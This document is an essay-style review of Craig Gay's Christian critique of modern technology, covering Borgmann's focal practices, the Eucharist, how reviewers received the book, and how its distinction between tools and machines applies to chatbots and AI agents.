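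A device supplies a commodity while keeping the machinery out of sight. *Living Creatively* describes devices as remote from the processes that operate them. In Borgmann's best-known example, a wood stove warmed the house only if somebody cut the wood, carried it in and lit it, and the family gathered around the stove. Central heating warms every room at the turn of a dial, so the family can spread out. Borgmann called the stove a focal thing, from the Latin *focus*, meaning hearth. Focal practices are the skilled, shared activities that keep such things at the centre of life, such as cooking and eating together. People rarely notice what they have given up. Christianity Today's *Eating the Supper of the Lamb in a Cool Whip Society* (2004) calls this "invisibility" Borgmann's recurring theme, because technology's assumptions now govern almost everything from the dinner table to democracy.

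The Eucharist fits Borgmann's description well. People have to turn up, and they eat and drink with others they may not have chosen. The bread and wine are products of technology, made by milling, baking and fermenting, so the rite does not set nature against human making. But even the Eucharist can become a device, as with the sealed plastic cups of juice, with a wafer under the lid, that church suppliers sell so that congregations don't need a loaf, a shared cup or any washing-up.

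Other theologians see a similar role for the rite. In *Real Presence Amid the Shallows*, Briola (2023) argues that the habits of attention the rite requires should shape the church's mission in a digital culture that makes attention and relationships shallow. Bass doubts that a weekly or monthly rite is enough.

### Two questions to ask of a technology

Gay's practical advice comes down to two questions:

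1. What kind of person am I trying to become?
2. Does this technology enhance my bodily engagement with other people and the world, or does it replace it?

Gay told Regent College that people must know their goal before they can know whether a technology will help them reach it. For Christians, he says, that goal is to become more like Christ. In the book he also asks whether technologies give us time to reflect and let us "dwell richly in places where we feel at home" (p. 178). According to a Goodreads reader, he says that if they don't, we should reform them or log off. He accepts that the answers will vary with the person and the circumstances.

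Gay's road bicycle easily passes his test. He rode everywhere until the end of university, gave it up as an adult and later rediscovered it, and he says no other material addition has enriched his life as much. The rider does the work, outdoors, on an actual road. An electric bicycle would be harder to judge, because the motor spares a fit commuter some useful effort but might get someone with bad knees out of the house. The answer depends on what the rider would do without the machine, and Gay's views on online degrees and church by video depend on the same question.

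Gay grants that online degrees let students join a programme without moving. In the interview with Bucher, he advised college administrators to keep face-to-face teaching wherever possible, citing Borgmann's warning that people who let technology come between them end up lonely. The case for studying in person is fairly clear for a student who could easily live near the campus, because an online degree would replace time spent with classmates and teachers. But it would not replace any classroom time for students who cannot move and would otherwise not study at all.

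Training a pastor may well need more personal contact than most degrees do. But *Seminary Online* (2018), which shares Gay's premises from the goodness of physical creation to the resurrection of the body, is increasingly open to distance education, even though it still considers face-to-face teaching best. A student who moves to Vancouver for seminary may leave behind a congregation, a job and an ageing parent, so by Gay's own standard, studying on a screen at home could be the more embodied choice.

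Gay's church met on Zoom from March 2020. That December he told Family Policy Matters that he was grateful for it as a stopgap, but that the church's future lay in "more embodiment, not less". He told The Christian Post that virtual-reality churches would be a "disaster", though he would allow them "as a last resort" for people who cannot come. His position implies that healthy people should attend in person in normal times and that housebound people should be able to join online. It is less clear what it implies for a mother with three small children and no car, or a man who finds crowds unbearable. A church that makes it easy for them to stay at home also makes it easy for everyone who would rather not come.

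Gay's Regent colleague Rikk Watts is more hopeful about online contact. Both men responded to lectures that Borgmann gave at the college in 2011, and *Being Human (body & spirit)* (2014) quotes Watts's suggestion that cyberspace might be "an agent of at least partial incarnation", because it can make absent people partly present. He compared it with his pocket Greek New Testament, which lets him converse with Mark, whom he has never met. The comparison is awkward for Gay, who praises the alphabet for preserving the apostles' testimony for people who could never meet them. Still, Gay's attitude to Zoom is more or less that of the writer of the Second Letter of John, who says he would rather not use paper and ink and hopes to visit and talk face to face.

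### Without the theology

A reader who is not a Christian can use much of this. Philosophers have asked what sort of person to become since before Aristotle, and Borgmann argued for focal practices mainly on philosophical grounds. But the question about character settles little by itself, because a transhumanist can sincerely want to become a person without a body. Only the question about bodily engagement rules that out, and Gay asks it because of the incarnation.

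A secular reader would need another reason, most likely evidence that people are happier and less lonely when they spend time together in person. That is a decent reason, but if a future headset relieved loneliness as well as a visit does, the secular reader would have to reconsider. Gay would not, because he believes God has already settled what bodies are worth. He also wants Christians to defend "the deeply personal quality of reality itself" (p. 202, quoted by Wu). Someone who thinks the universe is impersonal can still defend persons, but not the claim that reality itself is personal.

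Gay's teaching on suffering loses the most without Luther's God. Anyone can agree that hardship sometimes teaches patience. That alone is reason enough to cycle up a steep hill, but hardly enough to put up with a painful illness.

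## How did reviewers judge the book?

Most reviewers liked the book. Their objections are mainly about what Gay left out, and none of them argued that his thesis was wrong.

The best-known reviewer was Andy Crouch, a former executive editor of Christianity Today, who reviewed the book there in April 2019 alongside Jacob Shatzer's *Transhumanism and the Image of God*. James Bradley, an emeritus professor of mathematics at Calvin University, reviewed it for Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith that September. Alden Bass wrote about it for the Englewood Review of Books, Jackson Watts for the Helwys Society Forum, which Free Will Baptists run, and David Gill for The 313. Samuel Fornecker's review appeared in Reviews in Religion and Theology in 2021. Eddy Wu reviewed the book in Reading Religion in 2022, and Christa Strickler's *Gay's "Modern technology and the human future"* appeared in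 The Christian Librarian the same year. Bloggers also reviewed it, including Bob on Books, the Reagan Review and J. W. Wartick, in *Book Review*. All three disclosed that they had received a free copy from the publisher.

Hardly any of these reviews come from outside Christian publishing. Wu's appeared in Reading Religion, which belongs to the American Academy of Religion, a scholarly body with members of every faith and none, but Wu was studying apologetics, the defence of Christian belief, at a Baptist seminary. No secular newspaper or magazine seems to have reviewed the book. That is a pity, because Gay wrote his first chapter for sceptics as well as believers. Watts thinks the chapter gives everyone good reason to agree that automatic machines are not entirely beneficial, but Watts shares Gay's faith.

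The publisher's page also carries five endorsements, which deserve less weight because they are advertising. One comes from Loren Wilkinson, an emeritus professor at Gay's college. The endorsement from Kutter Callaway of Fuller Theological Seminary is more useful, because he describes himself as more optimistic about technology than Gay and still recommends the book as a corrective. The pastor John Ortberg writes that technology, like the human body, is "a good servant but a bad master". This is an odd recommendation, because Gay thinks that owning a slave dehumanises the master and regards the body as the means by which people love one another.

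### Praise for the synthesis and the attention to money

Bradley would give Gay's book to an educated, curious reader who is not a specialist. He would send readers who want the seminal critics of technology to Max Weber, Lewis Mumford, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Bass calls the book an excellent summary of an emerging Christian consensus, and Gill likes that Gay writes about technology's place in the whole of life and culture rather than about particular devices. Bradley finds the book readable, while the Reagan Review warns that people who struggle with academic theology will find it challenging.

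The reviewers praise Gay more as a good guide than as an original thinker. The exception is his treatment of money, which Watts counts among the more original and nuanced parts of the book and Bass among its most valuable contributions. Bob on Books makthe more precise point that it is rare to hear *Christians* reflect on what the logic of money has done to local shops and main streets. That seems right. Marx and Weber connected machinery with capital long before Gay did, but evangelical churchgoers don't often hear that their taste for cheap goods is part of the problem.

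Bradley also gives the clearest short statement of what is at stake in the book. On his reading, Gay contrasts a universe made by a personal God with an impersonal machine, which people may shape as they like because it has no purposes except theirs. A secular reviewer would probably have objected that the lack of other purposes doesn't entitle people to do as they like. Many atheists see no purpose in an old forest and still think it would be wrong to cut it down.

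### Crouch on diminishing returns

Crouch reads the book as a story about diminishing returns. He begins with *The Six Million Dollar Man*, a 1970s television series about an injured man whom the government rebuilds to be "better, stronger, faster". Since then, Crouch writes, obesity among American eight-year-olds has risen from roughly 5 per cent to about 15, and he also blames sitting in front of screens for much of the damage to adults' health. He is most troubled that economies may soon be able to grow without any improvement in human bodies or minds. According to Crouch, Gay thinks technology serves the economy or the state more than it serves ordinary people.

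Crouch's figures are vivid, but they concern health, which is not quite the same as the embodied engagement that Gay cares about. Drugs such as semaglutide now help people lose weight without moving more, which would improve Crouch's figures without increasing that engagement. Crouch was also a sympathetic reviewer, and later that year Gay recommended Crouch's book *The Tech-Wise Family*.

### Too little about AI

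Wu warns that readers who expect a critique of new AI systems "may be sorely disappointed". Gay mentions these systems throughout the book, but mainly as examples of automation. Wu would also have liked more examples of how particular technologies affect people.

Gay could reply that his subject was automation. Wu partly accepts this, and even calls the wide focus innovative, because other recent Christian books tend to worry about the ethics of one kind of AI. In Gay's defense, the book also came out almost four years before ChatGPT, and a detailed critique of the AI of 2018 would be of little use now.

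This is an adequate defence of the book Gay wrote, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to apply the book today, because his main distinction, between tools and machines, is hard to apply to a chatbot. Like a bicycle, which Gay counts as a tool, a chatbot does nothing until somebody starts it, but it then does nearly all the work. An AI agent that works for hours on a single instruction fits his definition of a machine much better, though it may run on the same software as the chatbot.

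The book's use of Martin Buber runs into a similar difficulty. Bradley reports that Gay thinks technology interferes with people's ability to enter I–Thou relationships, in which the other party can answer. But a chatbot can answer too. Gay would surely still call it an It, and he could say that nobody is there to mean the answers, but he would have to make that argument, which he didn't need to do for a power station or a search engine.

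### Whether automation frees people

Of the reviewers, Wartick comes closest to disputing the thesis. Gay argues that search engines and very short messages may be making people intellectually lazy, and that automatic systems deprive them of the chance to learn through experience (pp. 37–38). Wartick replies that online encyclopedias also lead people to further sources, and that automating basic tasks may free people to do things they had never tried.

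In his interview with Bucher, Gay answers that people in a money-driven civilisation fill the time they save. The history of working hours counts against this. The economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that Americans worked more than 3,000 hours a year in 1870, and they now work fewer than 1,900. Unions and laws contributed a good deal to the decline, but machines made the shorter year economically possible. Gay would have a stronger case if he asked what people do with their free time, since much of it goes to screens.

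Wartick also argues that if the technological worldview is as widespread as Gay believes, it may be too late for his remedy of slowing technology down, and teachers would do better to help people work with it. Gay has a decent reply for homes, churches and schools, because a family can keep phones away from the dinner table whatever the industry does. He has much less to offer an employee whose firm is automating, because the employee doesn't make that decision.

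### A weekly rite against a daily habit

Bass doubts that taking the Eucharist once a week or once a month will curb anyone's appetite for mastery, and says that Gay admits as much about himself in the personal conclusion. Bass thinks Christianity is a set of bodily practices that people carry out together, as well as a way of seeing. He asks for daily disciplines such as Sabbath, solitude and life in close community, which he calls "digital asceticism" after the writer Michael Sacasas.

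There is some truth in this, since Gay defends bodies but spends most of the book on ideas. His own figures also support Bass. Gay quotes a 2015 survey (pp. 31–32, quoted in a blog review from May 2019) which found that Americans check their phones 46 times a day on average, or 322 times a week. For people aged 18 to 24, it is 74 times a day, or 518 a week. Shatzer, whom Crouch reviews alongside Gay, calls such habits "liturgies of control" because they train people to want what transhumanists promise. If so, one weekly church rite has to counteract habits that people repeat hundreds of times between services.

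Bass does not mention the household inventory in chapter 5, and Gay also supports technology fasting. But these practices only partly meet Bass's request, because a fast is temporary and an inventory helps a family assess its situation without giving it anything to do on an ordinary evening.

Gay could make a better reply from his third chapter, where he follows Charles Taylor in criticising people who work on their own habits as if they were engineering a product. A programme of daily disciplines can easily become a self-improvement project of this kind. That seems a reason to choose the disciplines carefully rather than to do without them. A Sabbath, at least, is hard to turn into a productivity technique because its purpose is to stop working.

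Gill has a related worry about whether Christians can live and work by Gay's view of reality all week or will remember it only in church. Gay is not especially hopeful about this himself. He told Bucher that Christians are so far behind in speaking to the wider culture that it is hard to know where to begin.

Wartick, a Lutheran, has a different complaint about Gay's account of the Eucharist. He finds it deeply influenced by John Calvin and thinks it doesn't go far enough. Calvin taught that Christ's body is in heaven and that the Holy Spirit joins believers to it as they eat, whereas Lutherans believe that the body and blood are present in the bread and wine. A Lutheran may well feel that a book about embodiment should affirm that bodily presence. But Calvin thought that a truly human body has to be in one place at a time, and that a body present on thousands of altars at once would no longer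 be like ours. Since Gay insists that the risen Christ still has an ordinary human body, Calvin's view fits his argument at least as well as Luther's.

### Irenaeus and the cultural mandate

Watts finds some of the arguments repetitive. This is a small fault in a book that covers so much ground for non-specialists. Watts also notes that a line from George Grant drives Gay's effort, and he quotes it four times. The line is about how hard it is to "comprehend technique beyond its own dynamism", that is, to understand technology from outside the habits of mind it has given us.

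Watts's theological criticisms matter more. He says that Irenaeus's thought on creation, fall and redemption has tensions, and that Gay uses Augustine alongside Irenaeus. He doesn't specify the tensions, but one is that Irenaeus thought Adam and Eve were childlike and still had to mature, while Augustine thought God made them upright and they fell from that state. Salvation therefore looks more like growing up in Irenaeus than it does in Augustine, where it looks more like recovering what was lost.

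This hardly matters for Gay's main purpose, because both men believed that God made the body good and will raise it. It matters more for the question of how far human beings should develop themselves through their inventions. Gay's argument about the alphabet relies on some human growth, while his warnings about unintended consequences rely on a serious fall. A theologian can hold both ideas, but would then have to say which of the two each invention belongs to.

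Watts thinks the "cultural mandate" could have helped here. In Genesis 1:28 God tells the first humans to be fruitful, fill the earth and subdue it, and in the next chapter he puts Adam in a garden to work and take care of it. Reformed theologians, especially Dutch ones such as Abraham Kuyper, took these verses as a standing commission to develop what God had made, so making farms, cities, music and machines is part of humanity's purpose. As Watts says, many Christians believe the commission still holds after the fall. He thinks Gay hints at the mandate and should have said more about it.

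Gay's nearest equivalent is stewardship, which covers taking care of the garden much more than making things that were never in it. Bradley recommends the book to anyone who works professionally in technology, but an engineer who reads it will learn a good deal about what to be wary of and rather little about what God might want built. Gay may have held back because he blames Calvinists for helping to turn mastery into a duty, and "subdue" is an obvious text for that duty. But this makes it more important for him to explain what the word permits, so Watts seems to have found a real gap.

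Christians who favour AI have since used the same verse. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* describes AI as a divine gift for the human work "to fill and subdue", and finds the true human scale in Christ. Gay also measures humanity by Christ, so he couldn't dismiss this as secular thinking in religious language. He would have to argue that Christ's scale is the scale of a body, and that subduing the earth must stay within that scale.

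### Later use of the book

Few later writers on AI and theology seem to have discussed the book. Calvin University's online bibliography of faith and technology lists it, along with Crouch's review. But Beard's *Artificial Intelligence and Theology* (2024), a guide for theological librarians, leaves it out, though it includes several other books from 2018 and earlier. Wu's complaint may partly explain the omission, because a librarian facing questions about ChatGPT has little use for a general critique of automation. The guide does discuss embodiment, through the work of the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who argues that having a living body sets human beings apart from machines.

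In *Righteous AI*, Huizinga (2022) interviewed Christians who work in AI, technology and ethics about what their faith could add to AI ethics. One of her conclusions is that Christians should not try to transcend their humanity through AI. Gay argued for much the same conclusion four years earlier, but she does not cite him.

The most surprising omission of Gay's book is in *Can I Upload My Consciousness into the Body of a Dog?*, an essay by the pastor Anton Brown published by Christ Over All. Brown tests AI and transhumanism against creation, fall, redemption and consummation, the same four-part story that Gay uses, and like Gay he defends the body God made against plans to leave it. He writes that Christian authors have generally embraced both AI and transhumanism with little or no criticism, but he cites neither Gay nor Shatzer, who had both published such criticism by 2019.
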